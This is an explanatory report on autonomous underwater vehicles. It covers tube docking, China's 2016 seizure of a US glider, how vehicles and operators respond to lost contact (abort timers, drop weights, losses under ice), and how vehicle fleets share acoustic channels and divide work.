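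A vehicle perfectly centred in the tube has 4.5 inches, or 11 centimetres, of clearance on each side. Acoustic position fixes alone are too coarse for this, partly because they arrive late. During a 1.5-second delay, a vehicle at 3 knots moves 2.3 metres. Li, López-Benítez and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed delayed-information projection for underwater navigation under acoustic measurement latency*, simulated a correction for a delay of that length and reduced the average position error from 1.062 metres to 0.456. The remaining error is about four times the clearance, so the vehicle needs other guidance for the last few metres. A director at L3Harris, which makes a competing system, told Marine Technology News that the company began by teaching its vehicle with "flashlights and a hoop".

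Work on submarine recovery has continued. In July 2025 a newer HII vehicle entered a mock torpedo tube in Seneca Lake, New York, and HII has since won a Defense Innovation Unit contract for a recovery system, according to Baird Maritime's *US DoD unit selects technology for submarine-launched drones*. L3Harris announced a contract from the same unit in March 2026 (Daigle 2026, *Autonomous underwater vehicle delivery system garners U.S. DIU contract*). Neither account gives a success rate, which a submarine commander would need before relying on the method.

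### The glider China seized in 2016

On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took a US Navy glider from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (Cook, 2016) says the glider had just finished a pre-programmed survey and was returning to the survey ship USNS Bowditch. Bowditch was trying to recover it and a second glider when the Chinese ship launched a small boat and picked one up. According to the Pentagon's account in Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, everything happened within 500 yards. Bowditch demanded the glider back by radio, but the Chinese ship replied that it was returning to normal operations and left.

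The Chinese defence ministry gave a different account, reported in Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016). It said a naval lifeboat had found an "unidentified device", examined it to protect passing ships, and only then identified it as American. The ministry regretted that the United States had dramatised the matter and complained that US forces had long carried out reconnaissance and military surveys "within Chinese waters".

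The Pentagon said the glider was clearly marked, in international waters and a sovereign immune vessel, which no other state had the right to seize. The safety explanation is hard to reconcile with the radio calls, because even if the Chinese crew did not know what the device was when they picked it up, Bowditch was nearby and claiming it before they left. However, the details come mainly from the US side.

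China handed the glider over to the destroyer USS Mustin near where it had seized it. The Pentagon dates the handover to 19 December and the Chinese ministry to midday on the 20th, a difference time zones can explain. The ministry attributed the return to "friendly consultations", according to RSIS's *China returns US drone, but war of words goes on* (2016), while the Pentagon still called the seizure unlawful.

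The glider was unclassified and collected temperature, salinity and sound-speed data, so the United States probably lost little besides a few days' use. China would have held a vehicle carrying secret equipment for just as long. It took the glider even though the mother ship was within 500 yards, and a ship waiting to recover a vehicle may even show others where to look. A planner who expects foreign patrols can move the meeting point away from them, bring the vehicle up only when the recovery boat is ready, and encrypt its stored data. A log of the vehicle's GPS fixes would also help establish where it was if governments later disagree.

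## What the vessel does when an expected contact fails

If a vehicle surfaces for a scheduled contact and gets no answer, no one can tell it what to do next. Its orders therefore need a rule for deciding that contact is lost, and a fallback action. The people on shore need a matching rule for deciding when to send a ship or start a search.

### How each side decides that contact is lost

The Seaglider, an underwater glider from the University of Washington, normally calls a computer on shore by satellite after every dive. According to *SGX documentation* (2024), a guide from the university's Applied Physics Laboratory, the glider gets a GPS fix, places the call and exchanges files. If some files don't transfer, it waits and calls again, up to a set number of times. After the last failed attempt, it adds one to its count of missed contacts, plans its next dive and goes down. The laboratory's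 *Parameter Reference Manual* (2021) gives five attempts, one minute apart, as example settings.

A glider can record a missed contact even when its pilot has heard from it. This can happen when the glider sends its position but the link drops before all the files have transferred. After enough recorded misses, the glider may leave its route even though the pilot knows it is working. A planner can prevent this by counting a short exchange as a contact, in which the glider sends its position and receives an acknowledgement. The glider can also include its current count of misses in every message.

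The vessel and its pilot may also measure the wait differently. The Seaglider counts dives, but a pilot is more likely to count hours. A dive takes about three hours when the glider is working against a strong current and eight when currents are weak, so ten dives without contact could last 30 hours or 80.

A healthy vehicle can miss every contact window if a planner enters the schedule in local time when the vehicle runs on universal time. The vehicle then surfaces an hour or more from the right time, and a GPS fix will not help because the error is in the schedule. Ordinary clock drift is rarely the cause, since a clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains less than a minute in a month.

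### How long to wait

Suppose a healthy vehicle succeeds in nine out of ten of its 12-hour check-ins, and each attempt is independent of the others. If p is the chance of a miss, k the number of misses in a row before anyone acts, and T the interval, then:

chance of a false alarm = pᵏ

longest delay = kT

| Misses in a row before acting | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days | Average delay after a real failure | Longest delay |
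|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99.8% | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 1% | 42% | 18 hours | 24 hours |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5% | 30 hours | 36 hours |

Launching a search after one missed contact would mean about six searches a month for a vehicle with nothing wrong with it. Waiting for three missed contacts nearly eliminates false alarms, but by then a vehicle moving at 3 knots could be 200 kilometres from its last known position, and searchers would have to cover nine times as much sea as after one.

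This arithmetic does not hold when one cause blocks several windows. A two-day storm can block four in a row. A broken antenna or an opponent jamming the satellite link across the whole area blocks all of them. Suppose the vehicle still misses one contact in ten overall, but after any miss the next attempt fails seven times in ten. The chance of three misses in a row is then 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.9%, which is 49 times the figure in the table. To reduce it to 0.1%, operators would have to wait for 14 misses in a row, which takes a week.

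Operators should also worry less about consecutive missed contacts when misses tend to come in runs. If the vehicle has a one in 1,000 chance of being lost in any 12 hours and misses are independent, then after three misses in a row it is slightly more likely to be lost than healthy. If misses come in runs like those above, the chance that it is lost is only about 2%.

Operators learn more from other evidence than from counting more missed contacts. They can check the weather at the vehicle's position, whether the satellite network is working, and whether other vehicles nearby are getting through. The vehicle can also spread its attempts over several hours or change position between attempts.

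The waiting period also has to be shorter than the battery life. A REMUS 300 runs for at most 30 hours, so a rule that waits 36 hours would never take effect. If the vehicle checks in every two hours instead, three missed check-ins take six hours.

### The fallback actions

The table lists the main choices. Most missions need several of them in sequence, such as trying another channel after one missed contact, continuing the mission after two, and returning after three.

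| Action | Right when | Harm when wrong | For a surface vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The vehicle's own checks are normal and it has another chance of contact later | A faulty vehicle moves further from help | Safe only if the vessel can avoid traffic without help |
| Try another channel | The vehicle has a second link and its orders allow it to transmit | It uses energy and reveals itself, and the same fault may affect both links | Switch between satellite and radio; a jammer may block both |
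| Go to the next rendezvous | The vehicle knows its position and someone will be there | It arrives to find no one, with less battery left | Meet an escort or wait off a port |
| Surface and signal | The water above is open and searchers are friendly | A ship hits it, a foreign crew takes it, or ice traps it | Show lights and broadcast position, which also helps an opponent |
| Wait | The cause is probably temporary, such as a storm | The battery runs down or a current carries the vehicle away | Hold position outside traffic; a vessel that loses power will drift |
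| Rest on the seabed | The bottom is firm and shallow enough, and the vehicle needs to hide or save energy | Mud or a net holds it, and searchers cannot see it | Impossible; anchoring in shallow water is the nearest equivalent |
| Return | The vehicle has enough energy and a safe route | It gives up useful work, or brings a fault into a busy harbour | The route may cross shipping lanes or lead an opponent to the base |
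| Disable itself | Capture, or danger to others, would be worse than losing the vehicle | It destroys a healthy vehicle because of a bad link | Stopping the engine leaves an obstacle in the water |

According to the Seaglider manual, the pilot can set the glider in advance to combine several of these actions. By default, after too many missed contacts, the glider pumps as much oil as it can into an external bladder so that it floats higher and lifts its antenna further out of the water, in case waves were blocking the signal. It then continues diving. In one combination from the manual, the glider pumps the maximum amount of oil after one missed contact. After ten, it stays near its current position and spends extra time at the surface between dives, which gives searchers a chance to find it by eye, by sound or through Argos, a satellite system that locates transmitters.

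The glider can also switch to text messages, sending its position and checking for replies. It accepts a reply as an order only if it carries the right signature. A text may get through when a longer data call fails, though a broken antenna would stop both. The REMUS 100's second channel is acoustic. Rutgers University's *REMUS Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* describes a surface unit that can track the vehicle and send it commands such as "abort mission". The manufacturer's sheet for a newer model, *REMUS 100M* (2022), also lists orders to loiter or change course. These commands work only if a boat is within acoustic range.

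If the pilot decides that the Seaglider should stop work and wait for collection, it enters what the manual calls recovery. It floats at the surface and, with the example settings, calls about every ten minutes. If calls keep failing, an optional setting makes the pauses between them 30 times longer, so it calls about every four hours and its battery lasts longer. A pilot with an urgent order may then have to wait up to about four hours to send it.

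To return, the glider heads for an "escape target" that the pilot chose earlier. If it has no target or cannot determine its position, it steers to one side of a preset compass heading, for example by ten degrees. Each time the seabed becomes 5% shallower, it switches to the same angle on the other side, which may steer it away from a shore it cannot locate.

The laboratory's *RevE software notes* describe a command that scuttles the Seaglider by tipping its nose down and opening a valve. Another command overwrites its memory card with random data. Both require confirmation, which is sensible because neither action can be undone. If a vehicle has to disable itself while out of contact, no one can confirm the order, so the trigger should be more specific than lost contact, such as a sensor detecting that someone is opening the hull. An armed vehicle may also need to disarm itself.

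### Timers, limits and drop weights

Some faults need a response before the next contact is due. The Seaglider stops diving and goes into recovery if it sinks too deep, stays down too long or runs its battery too low. The manual's example limits are 1,090 metres, 24 hours and 8 volts. The Seaglider also has a watchdog, a timer on its own chip that restarts the computer if the software freezes. The pilot decides beforehand whether the glider will resume diving after a restart or wait at the surface.

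Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum Glider Operations Manual* (2010) describes three levels of abort, each of which relies on less of the glider's software:

- A synchronous abort drops the mission orders but still uses the software that controls the glider's movement to bring it up. It ends when the glider detects that it has reached the surface.
- An out-of-band abort bypasses the movement software too and uses only the simple programs that run the pump and radios. A person has to end it, even after the glider has surfaced.
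- A hardware abort needs no software at all. A separate circuit brings the glider up even if the main computer has failed.

The circuit has its own timer, which restarts each time the glider gets a GPS fix or someone types a command. If the timer runs out, the circuit switches on an air pump, an Argos beacon and a burn wire. The current corrodes through the wire in about 15 minutes in salt water, or four hours in fresh water, and a spring then ejects a 470-gram lead weight. A separate battery pack keeps the timer, wire and beacon working if the main power fails.

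Dropping the lead weight gives the glider about 430 grams of lift, allowing for the water the lead displaced. If the pump of a 200-metre glider jams at its heaviest setting, the glider is about 260 grams too heavy, so it will still rise unless it has also taken in a quarter of a litre of water.

The software should abort before the hardware timer runs out, because the timer then drops the glider's weight, which usually ends the mission. In the manual's sample mission, the software aborts after 7,000 seconds without a timer reset, 200 seconds before a two-hour hardware timer would run out. At the speed and angle the manual gives, the glider rises about 0.2 metres per second, or 40 metres in 200 seconds, which is enough for the sample mission's 5-metre dives. From 1,000 metres the climb would take about 85 minutes, so with the same 200-second margin the glider would probably drop its weight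 on the way up. Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum G2 Glider Operators Training Guide* (2012) sets the software limit at 13.5 hours, two and a half hours before a 16-hour hardware timer would run out, which is more than enough for that climb. The 2010 manual gives the hardware timer as 18 hours in one place and as either 2 or 16 in another, so a planner should check the glider itself.

Other vehicles carry similar equipment. WHOI lists an emergency transponder and a drop weight for the REMUS 6000. An emergency locator beacon is optional on the REMUS 100M, but a buyer should probably include it. The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* describes how a British team used a beacon to find a survey vehicle, Autosub3, on the seabed. A faulty navigation sensor had sent it the wrong way, and it had hit the bottom and become caught in a discarded fishing net. The team was short of time,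 so it left the vehicle there, and another ship recovered it a few weeks later.

During a trial off south-west England, an altimeter fault sent the underwater vehicle Autosub2 ploughing through soft sediment until it stopped. According to *Muddy Nose*, so much mud had collected in its nose that it was too heavy to surface even after dropping its abort weight. A vehicle whose fallback is to rest on a muddy seabed runs a similar risk.

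### When the fallback makes things worse

Most of these safety systems bring the vehicle to the surface, which is impossible under ice. A vehicle that drops its weight there will rise and press against the underside of the ice, where no one can pick it up. Autosub2 was lost on 16 February 2005 beneath 250 metres of ice and 15 kilometres from the open sea, according to Griffiths and Trembanis (2007). The National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action* says that the team knew the vehicle's exact position from its beacon but had no way to recover it.

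In early 2024 the Swedish vehicle Ran failed to appear at its rendezvous point after a long dive under Antarctica's Dotson Ice Shelf. The research ship Araon, already on its way home, turned back, and the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones, according to the University of Gothenburg's *underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*. They found nothing, and the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, which used Ran's data, reports that the vehicle is probably still deep under the ice shelf. The rendezvous was the only expected contact, so the team had no earlier warning and no recent position to search from.

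The Seaglider has a rule for water that may have ice above it. It surfaces only if:

T > T_f + m(c − 1)

Here T is the water temperature, T_f the water's freezing point, m a safety margin and c a code for ice conditions, read from an onboard map. Water close to freezing suggests ice overhead. If the water freezes at −1.8°C and the margin is 0.3°C, a code of 3 means the glider surfaces only in water warmer than −1.2°C. Otherwise it stays down, even if it has missed several contacts.

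A vehicle waiting for help in a shipping lane is in more danger than one making a routine call because it stays at the surface much longer. The surfacing patent's limit is a 70% chance that no ship will come within 500 metres during a five-minute stay. At a place that just meets this limit, the chance over an hour is 1.4% if traffic stays the same. A vehicle that can still manoeuvre should leave the lane before surfacing to wait.

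Currents can also carry a waiting vehicle into foreign waters. A current of 0.5 metres per second moves it 43 kilometres in a day, nearly twice the width of a 12-nautical-mile territorial sea. A foreign navy may then seize it, as China's navy did with a US glider in 2016. Near a border, the vehicle may do better to hold position underwater and surface briefly to call.

An abort can bring a vessel to the surface when its planned dive would be safer. Suppose a commander orders a 200-metre Slocum glider to stay down for 18 hours while a foreign patrol passes. After 16 hours without a GPS fix, a hardware timer runs out, and the glider drops its weight and surfaces while the patrol is still there. It can't dive again, because without the weight it floats even at its heaviest pump setting. Changing the mission file would not prevent this, since the hardware timer depends on a jumper (a small removable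 connector) on a circuit board inside the glider.

Software limits can cause the same problem. The Slocum glider ranks its instructions by their order in the mission file, so one near the top can interrupt any below it. In the sample mission, a rule near the top makes the glider surface after 20 minutes without communication. A log from Rutgers University (2022) records a glider surfacing for a similar reason, "no comms for a while". *TWR AUV Course notes 2010* (2010) advises setting an abort for lost communication late enough for the mission's other instructions to act first.

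### Aborting early or finishing the mission

People who favour aborting early argue that a missed contact may be the first sign of a fault that will get worse, so the vehicle should return while it still has the energy. Those who favour finishing the mission argue that most missed contacts have nothing to do with the vehicle's health, and that every unnecessary abort wastes ship time and loses data.

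A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Let a be the chance of losing the vehicle if it aborts and c the chance if it continues. V is the value of the vehicle, D the value of the data already aboard and M the value of the data it has still to collect. If the operators get the data only when they recover the vehicle, continuing is better when:

(1 − c)M > (c − a)(V + D)

If the vehicle and its data are worth $1 million, the remaining work is worth $100,000 and aborting carries a 1% risk of losing the vehicle and data, the vehicle should continue if the risk of doing so is below 10%. Under ice, turning back may be nearly as risky as going on, which favours finishing. In open water, an abort may disrupt the mission very little. In a Rutgers University log (2026), a glider aborted on 10 March after exceeding a time limit, and about two hours later it had reached a waypoint and was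 in contact at the surface.

The two risks are hard to estimate because the evidence is often lost with the vehicle. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, attributed the loss to a technical failure but could not identify the exact cause without the vehicle. The inquiry recommended reliability analyses before future Autosub missions, and Griffiths and Trembanis responded by asking experts to judge the risks. Such estimates are uncertain, but they give a planner a better basis than instinct for setting the rule.

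In the ten-day survey, suppose the vehicle last made contact at hour 96, then missed its check-ins at hours 108, 120 and 132, and has now mapped a third of block B. If it goes home, it will arrive at hour 154 and lose 86 hours of possible mapping, since the ship will wait until hour 240. It should finish if the only fault is a broken antenna, but going home may save it if it has a slow leak. The vehicle can check for a leak, a weak battery or a navigation fault better than anyone on shore, so its orders could be to finish if those checks are normal and return if they are not. The ship's crew also need to know this rule, or they may start searching when the vehicle doesn't arrive at hour 154, even though it is still mapping block B.

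## Coordinating several underwater vehicles

Underwater vehicles in a group have to share one slow acoustic channel. Brigham Young University runs a research fleet called CoUGARs, whose base design costs less than $3,000 per vehicle. Durrant, Meyers and colleagues (2025) report in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* that the fleet's link carries 30 bytes every four seconds. A lead vehicle polls two followers in turn for their status, moving on to the other if one does not reply within four seconds. Each 28-byte reply contains the follower's position, orientation, depth and a set of status flags.

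If ten vehicles took four-second turns to transmit, each would transmit once every 40 seconds. A vehicle at 1.5 metres per second moves 60 metres in that time, and two vehicles heading towards each other at that speed close by 120 metres. They cannot hold a tight formation by exchanging positions at this rate. A planner would do better to keep them apart by assigning separate areas or depths, and to reserve messages for information the other vehicles cannot work out without them.

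### Sharing the channel

Two messages that reach a receiver at the same time usually spoil each other, so the group needs a rule for who transmits when. One method gives every vehicle a fixed time slot. The slot has to be long enough for the message and for the sound to reach the most distant member before the next vehicle starts:

slot = L / R + D / c

Each vehicle's time slot lasts L/R + D/c, where L is the length of the message in bits, R the data rate, D the greatest distance between any two vehicles and c the speed of sound. For a 30-byte message and a group spread over 3 kilometres, a modem that sends 80 bits per second needs 3 seconds to send the message, and the sound needs 2 seconds to travel. Ten vehicles then take 50 seconds to report. A modem that sends 2,000 bits per second is 25 times faster, but the ten vehicles still take 21 seconds, because sending the message takes only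 0.12 seconds while the travel time remains 2 seconds. The channel carries no new data for 94% of each slot. Radio would cross the same 3 kilometres in 10 microseconds, so networks on land lose almost no time to signal travel.

Time slots also require the vehicles' clocks to agree. A clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains 1.7 seconds a day. If another vehicle's clock runs equally slow, the two clocks will be 3.5 seconds apart after a day, and the vehicles will be transmitting in each other's slots. Vehicles can correct their clocks from GPS when they surface, or carry more accurate clocks.

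Polling, the method CoUGARs uses, avoids the clock problem because followers transmit only when the leader sends a request. The request and reply take a total of 4 seconds to cross the water at 3 kilometres but only 0.4 seconds at 300 metres, so polling suits a group that stays close to its leader. Its weakness is that if the leader failed, even working followers would stop transmitting because they would receive no requests. CoUGARs also has a fixed beacon through which a person can follow the mission and order the vehicles to abort.

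With random access, a vehicle transmits whenever it has something to send. If other vehicles start m messages per second between them, and each message lasts t seconds, the chance that a given message avoids a collision is about:

P = e^(−2mt)

Suppose ten vehicles each send a report at random times, once every 40 seconds on average. Only 26% of messages get through without a collision if each lasts 3 seconds, compared with 95% if each lasts 0.12 seconds. Random access therefore works well with a fast modem and short messages, the same conditions in which fixed slots waste the most time. Listening before transmitting helps less than it does on land, because sound takes about two seconds to travel 3 kilometres underwater, and a vehicle that far away may already be transmitting before the listener can hear it.

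Researchers have tried to combine these methods. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, the source of the X300 example, reviews two such schemes. In one, a control vehicle adjusts the slot lengths each round. In the other, vehicles switch between two ways of transmitting as traffic grows. Both performed better than older schemes, but the tests were simulations. A simpler compromise is to give each vehicle a slot for routine reports and leave one slot open for urgent ones, so a vehicle with a leak does not have to wait 50 seconds for its turn.

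### Making messages smaller

Ordinary computer formats are much too large for these links. Schneider and Schmidt, in *Goby-Acomms version 2*, point out that the Internet Protocol adds at least 20 bytes of addressing to every message, while acoustic links commonly allow only 32 bytes in total. Their alternative is the Dynamic Compact Control Language (DCCL), which they introduced in *The Dynamic Compact Control Language* (2010). Whoever designs a message states the smallest and largest value of each entry and how precise it has to be. DCCL then uses only as many bits as it needs to tell the possible values apart:

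bits = log₂((max − min) / step + 1), rounded up

An east–west position within a 10-kilometre area, to the nearest metre, has 10,001 possible values. Thirteen bits can represent 8,192 values and 14 bits can represent 16,384, so the entry takes 14 bits. A full position report might look like this:

| Entry | Range and precision | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | One of 256 | 8 |
| Sender | 0 to 31 | 5 |
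| Time | Seconds since midnight | 17 |
| Position east | 0 to 10,000 m, to 1 m | 14 |
| Position north | 0 to 10,000 m, to 1 m | 14 |
| Depth | 0 to 200 m, to 1 m | 8 |
| Heading | 0 to 359 degrees, to 1 degree | 9 |
| Speed | 0 to 2.5 m/s, to 0.1 m/s | 5 |
| Battery | 0 to 100%, to 1% | 7 |
| Faults | Seven yes-or-no flags | 7 |

The total is 94 bits, plus two to fill out the last byte of the header, making 12 bytes. Storing the ten entries as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take 40 bytes, too many for a CoUGARs packet. Two 12-byte reports would fit, so a vehicle could send its own and pass on a neighbour's in the same turn. Durrant and colleagues have not yet compressed their 28-byte message but expect to.

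A vehicle that strays outside the 10-kilometre area cannot report a valid position, which is when the other vehicles most need it. Doubling the area's length and width adds only two bits to the report. The time entry leaves out the date. Schneider and Schmidt also omit it and assume that the message arrives within half a day of being sent. A vehicle that stores a report for a day before passing it on would need a longer time entry.

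Predictable values can take even fewer bits if the software gives short codes to the likely ones and long codes to the rest. Schneider and Schmidt tested this on 24,420 positions that a vehicle recorded in the Tyrrhenian Sea. A method that adapted to the vehicle's movement needed 91% fewer bits than 32-bit numbers, or about 9 bits for a position in three dimensions. If a code depends on earlier messages, a receiver on a bad link that misses one may misread the next. GobySoft's *DCCL* is now a separate open-source project, and its current packages are version 4.

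The vehicles in the LANTERNFISH exercise saved data by sending short updates. According to Bedrock Ocean (2026), Integer's software kept an onshore model of each vehicle, so each vehicle had to send only enough data to keep its model accurate.

### Dividing the work

Suppose three vehicles are searching an area for mines, and the planner assigns each a strip that takes 40 hours. If the strips are assigned before launch, the vehicles don't need to exchange messages. But if vehicle 2 stops after 10 hours, a quarter of the whole area remains unsearched, and people may not find out until recovery. The orders could tell vehicles 1 and 3 to divide the rest of the strip if they finish their own without having heard from vehicle 2, which would take them 15 hours each. If vehicle 2 only had a broken modem, they would repeat its work. They should start with the lines it was due to search last, because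 these are the most likely to be unfinished.

The planner can also write rules that depend on what a vehicle senses. HII (2026) illustrates its software with a scenario in which one REMUS detects a suspicious object and another diverts on its own to classify it, but reports no trial. Such a rule needs one message per object, but if the classifying vehicle fails, any further objects the searching vehicle finds go uninspected. The searching vehicle could keep a list of unanswered reports and, if it has a suitable sensor, inspect those objects itself at the end.

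Rules can also govern the spacing between vehicles. *Evropské podvodní drony se řídí jako rybí hejno*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz on a European project, compares the vehicles to a school of fish, in which each fish keeps its distance from its nearest neighbours and matches their course and speed. A vehicle that relies on its neighbours' signals to do this cannot keep clear of one that has stopped transmitting, which is another reason to give each vehicle a separate depth.

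An auction lets the group choose the most suitable vehicle for an unplanned job. For example, vehicle 1 finds an object that needs a closer look and broadcasts its position. Each vehicle works out how many minutes it would lose by going there. Vehicle 1 would lose 25, vehicle 2 would lose 18 and vehicle 3 would lose 9. Vehicles 2 and 3 send these figures as bids, but vehicle 3's does not arrive. At the deadline, vehicle 1 compares the bids it has, including its own, and gives the job to vehicle 2. The object still gets inspected, but the group loses nine more minutes than if vehicle 3's bid had arrived.

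Losing a later message does more harm. If vehicle 2 never receives the message that it has won, no vehicle goes. If it sets off but its acknowledgement is lost, vehicle 1 may give the job to vehicle 3, and vehicles 2 and 3 both go. Adding more acknowledgements always leaves some doubt, because the last one can fail to arrive. The planner has to choose which mistake is more acceptable. Vehicle 1 should offer an inspection again if it receives no acknowledgement, because sending two vehicles is better than sending none. It should wait if the job must not be done twice, as with using a neutralising charge.

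Some auctions have no auctioneer. Every vehicle broadcasts its bid and works out the winner from the bids it has. With the same lost bid, the three vehicles disagree:

| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own bid, in minutes lost | 25 | 18 | 9 |
| Bids it knows about | 25, 18 | 25, 18 | 25, 18, 9 |
| Vehicle it expects to go | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Vehicles 2 and 3 both set off for the same spot because vehicle 2 missed vehicle 3's lower bid. If each vehicle repeats its bid as it leaves, vehicle 2 may receive the lower bid this time and turn back. Either kind of auction also needs a time limit for the job, so that the group can offer it again if the winner fails on the way.

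With an auctioneer, a round takes five messages for three vehicles and 12 for ten, or 20 and 48 seconds at four seconds per message. That delay is worthwhile if the auction saves nine minutes of travel, but it is too long for deciding which vehicle should turn first to avoid a rock.

A leader can assign the jobs, which takes fewer messages, but the group stalls if the leader fails and the others wait for instructions. To avoid this, the orders can name successors, so that vehicle 2 takes over if it hears nothing from the leader for ten minutes, and vehicle 3 takes over if it hears nothing from either for twenty. However, the leader may still be working and only be out of range of vehicle 2, in which case two leaders would give different orders. Numbering each period of leadership helps, because a vehicle that hears from both can follow the one with the higher number, and the old leader can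 step down when it hears that number. Requiring a new leader to reach more than half the group before it acts would prevent two from acting at once, but no vehicle could lead if the group were too scattered for any of them to reach that many.

Vehicles can also work separately and meet at fixed times to exchange data, as in Yordanova's method for mine hunting. If each vehicle travels 2 kilometres each way to a meeting every six hours at 1.5 metres per second, the round trip takes 44 minutes, or 12% of its time. At the meeting, the vehicles are close enough to exchange a sonar image in minutes. If one does not appear, the others could wait indefinitely and lose the rest of the mission. The orders should therefore specify a time limit for waiting, a second meeting point, and which vehicle takes over the missing one's area.

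### Correcting one another's positions

A vehicle that surfaces for a GPS fix, or carries much better navigation equipment than the others, can help the others correct their position estimates. It transmits its position by sound, and another vehicle calculates the range from the signal's travel time.

If the vehicles have accurate clocks, one broadcast lets every listener calculate its distance from the sender. The clocks must be much more accurate than time slots require, because an error of one millisecond changes the calculated distance by 1.5 metres, and the 1.7-second daily drift above would change it by 2.6 kilometres. Alternatively, a listener can send a request and time the reply on its own clock. This works with ordinary clocks but requires a separate exchange for each vehicle.

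A range measurement gives the distance to another vehicle but not its direction. Suppose a vehicle believes it is 2,000 metres east of the leader but measures a range of 1,700 metres. It can correct the 300-metre error along the line between them, but it learns almost nothing about its error to the north or south until it gets a range from a different direction. The leader should therefore move around the group, because if it stays to the west, each range corrects the same part of the error. CoUGARs vehicles can also measure the angle at which a signal arrives. Durrant and colleagues have recorded such data from several vehicles in the water, but their earlier results on cooperative positioning come from simulation.

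Vehicles that correct one another's position estimates can count the same information twice. Suppose vehicles 1 and 2 both took their positions from the same GPS fix and have the same 10-metre error. Vehicle 2 sends its estimate, and vehicle 1 treats it as independent evidence. Averaging two independent, equally accurate estimates reduces the expected error by a factor of √2, so vehicle 1 now calculates an error of 7.1 metres. It sends its new estimate back, and vehicle 2 calculates an error of 5.8 metres. After six messages, vehicle 2 calculates an error of 2.2 metres, though both vehicles are still 10 metres off. A vehicle that underestimates its error may reject a correct measurement as a fault, or stay submerged when it needs a new fix.

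A standard remedy is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997 and Carrillo-Arce and colleagues applied to teams of robots in 2013. *CONSORT* (2026), a study of how robots can plan their movements to help each other navigate without GPS, cites both. For position along one direction, the method combines two estimates like this:

1 / P = ω / P₁ + (1 − ω) / P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the squares of the two expected errors, P is the square of the combined one, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Because the two weights, ω and 1 − ω, add up to 1, two estimates with 10-metre errors combine into one that still has a 10-metre error, however often the vehicles exchange them. The method can still help when the estimates are accurate in different directions. If one has an error of 10 metres east–west and 100 north–south, and the other has the reverse, equal weights give an error of 14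 metres in both directions. If the estimates were known to be independent, the combined error would be 10 metres, so the method gives up some accuracy for safety.

Sending corrections in only one direction is simpler still. If the surfacing vehicle corrects the others and never accepts corrections from them, its own information cannot come back to it. But the group then depends on one vehicle.

### What groups have done at sea

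The ROS-DESERT trial measured message loss between vehicles in unusual detail. It took place off the Gulf of La Spezia on 19 November 2025, in water about 108 metres deep, and used three vehicles: a leader, a follower, and an X300 that floated at the surface as a buoy. The vehicles shared the channel in three time slots. The follower first sent 100 packets of 64 bytes while both submerged vehicles were at arbitrary depths. The leader then dived to 40 metres, measuring the speed of sound on the way, and ordered the follower to the depth where sound was slowest, because sound bends towards that depth and stays there. The follower sent another 100 packets from that depth.

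| Distance at the start | Packets received at arbitrary depths | Packets received at the chosen depth |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 98 | 59 |
| 265 m | 78 | 35 |
| 960 m | 9 | 15 |
| 1,030 m | 15 | 17 |

The researchers conclude that changing depth helped at about a kilometre and made a negligible difference at shorter range, but their numbers do not support this well. At the two longer distances, reception rose from 24 to 32 packets out of 200, which could be chance. At the shorter ones it fell from 176 to 94, a large drop. The vehicles may have drifted, and no one controlled their headings, even though reception was best when they were stern to stern and worst when they were bow to bow. The researchers also write that crashes ended the 120-metre trial without any data, yet they list results for it.

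The same team's simulation predicted almost no packet loss at 500 metres, even at arbitrary depths, but at sea the follower lost 22 packets in 100 at 265 metres. In simulation, moving to the chosen depth reduced losses at 1,000 metres by more than 95%, but at sea it reduced them only from 85 packets to 83 at 1,030 metres.

These losses affect every method of dividing work. If 15% of packets arrive and each attempt is independent, a vehicle has to send an order 15 times to have a 90% chance of getting it through. At the trial's rate of about one packet every five seconds, this takes about 75 seconds. An auction that needs five messages would almost never finish if each were sent only once. To order the follower to a new depth, the leader rose close to the surface and then repeated the order every five seconds as it descended, so that a follower in a shadow zone when the leader was at one depth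 might receive the order from another.

Larger groups have also been tested at sea, but with less published detail. The European Defence Agency's *EDA project develops technology for underwater drones to move in swarms* (2026) describes SABUVIS II, a four-year, €3.7 million project by Poland, Germany, Portugal and Slovenia. The partners tested mixed groups of vehicles in Poland, Germany and Portugal. The agency claims that the vehicles share data in real time and that if one fails, another compensates. It does not say how many vehicles took part, how many messages they lost, or whether anyone switched a vehicle off to see if another would compensate. According to Centrum.cz, the vehicles exchange positions with JANUS, which is slow, so "real time" probably means an update every several seconds at best.

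Eleven gliders with directional listening equipment worked together to detect and locate underwater targets in a 2025 NATO exercise, according to *Underwater glider swarm demonstrates persistent maritime surveillance and ASW barrier operations* from JASCO, one of the companies involved. Gliders surface regularly, so a group of them can coordinate by satellite and depends less on acoustic communication than vehicles that stay underwater.

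Vehicles have also moved to repair a network. In UAN11, a field experiment in Norwegian waters, small vehicles worked with three fixed nodes and a surface station. When a vehicle detected that it had lost its link, it moved on its own until it was back in acoustic range.

### Coordination learned in simulation

Many recent papers use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Several simulated vehicles can learn together how to share a task. In *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that most of this work assumes messages arrive promptly, reliably and with few drawbacks. They propose including delay, interference and the risk of detection in the training, so that a vehicle learns which observations are worth sending.

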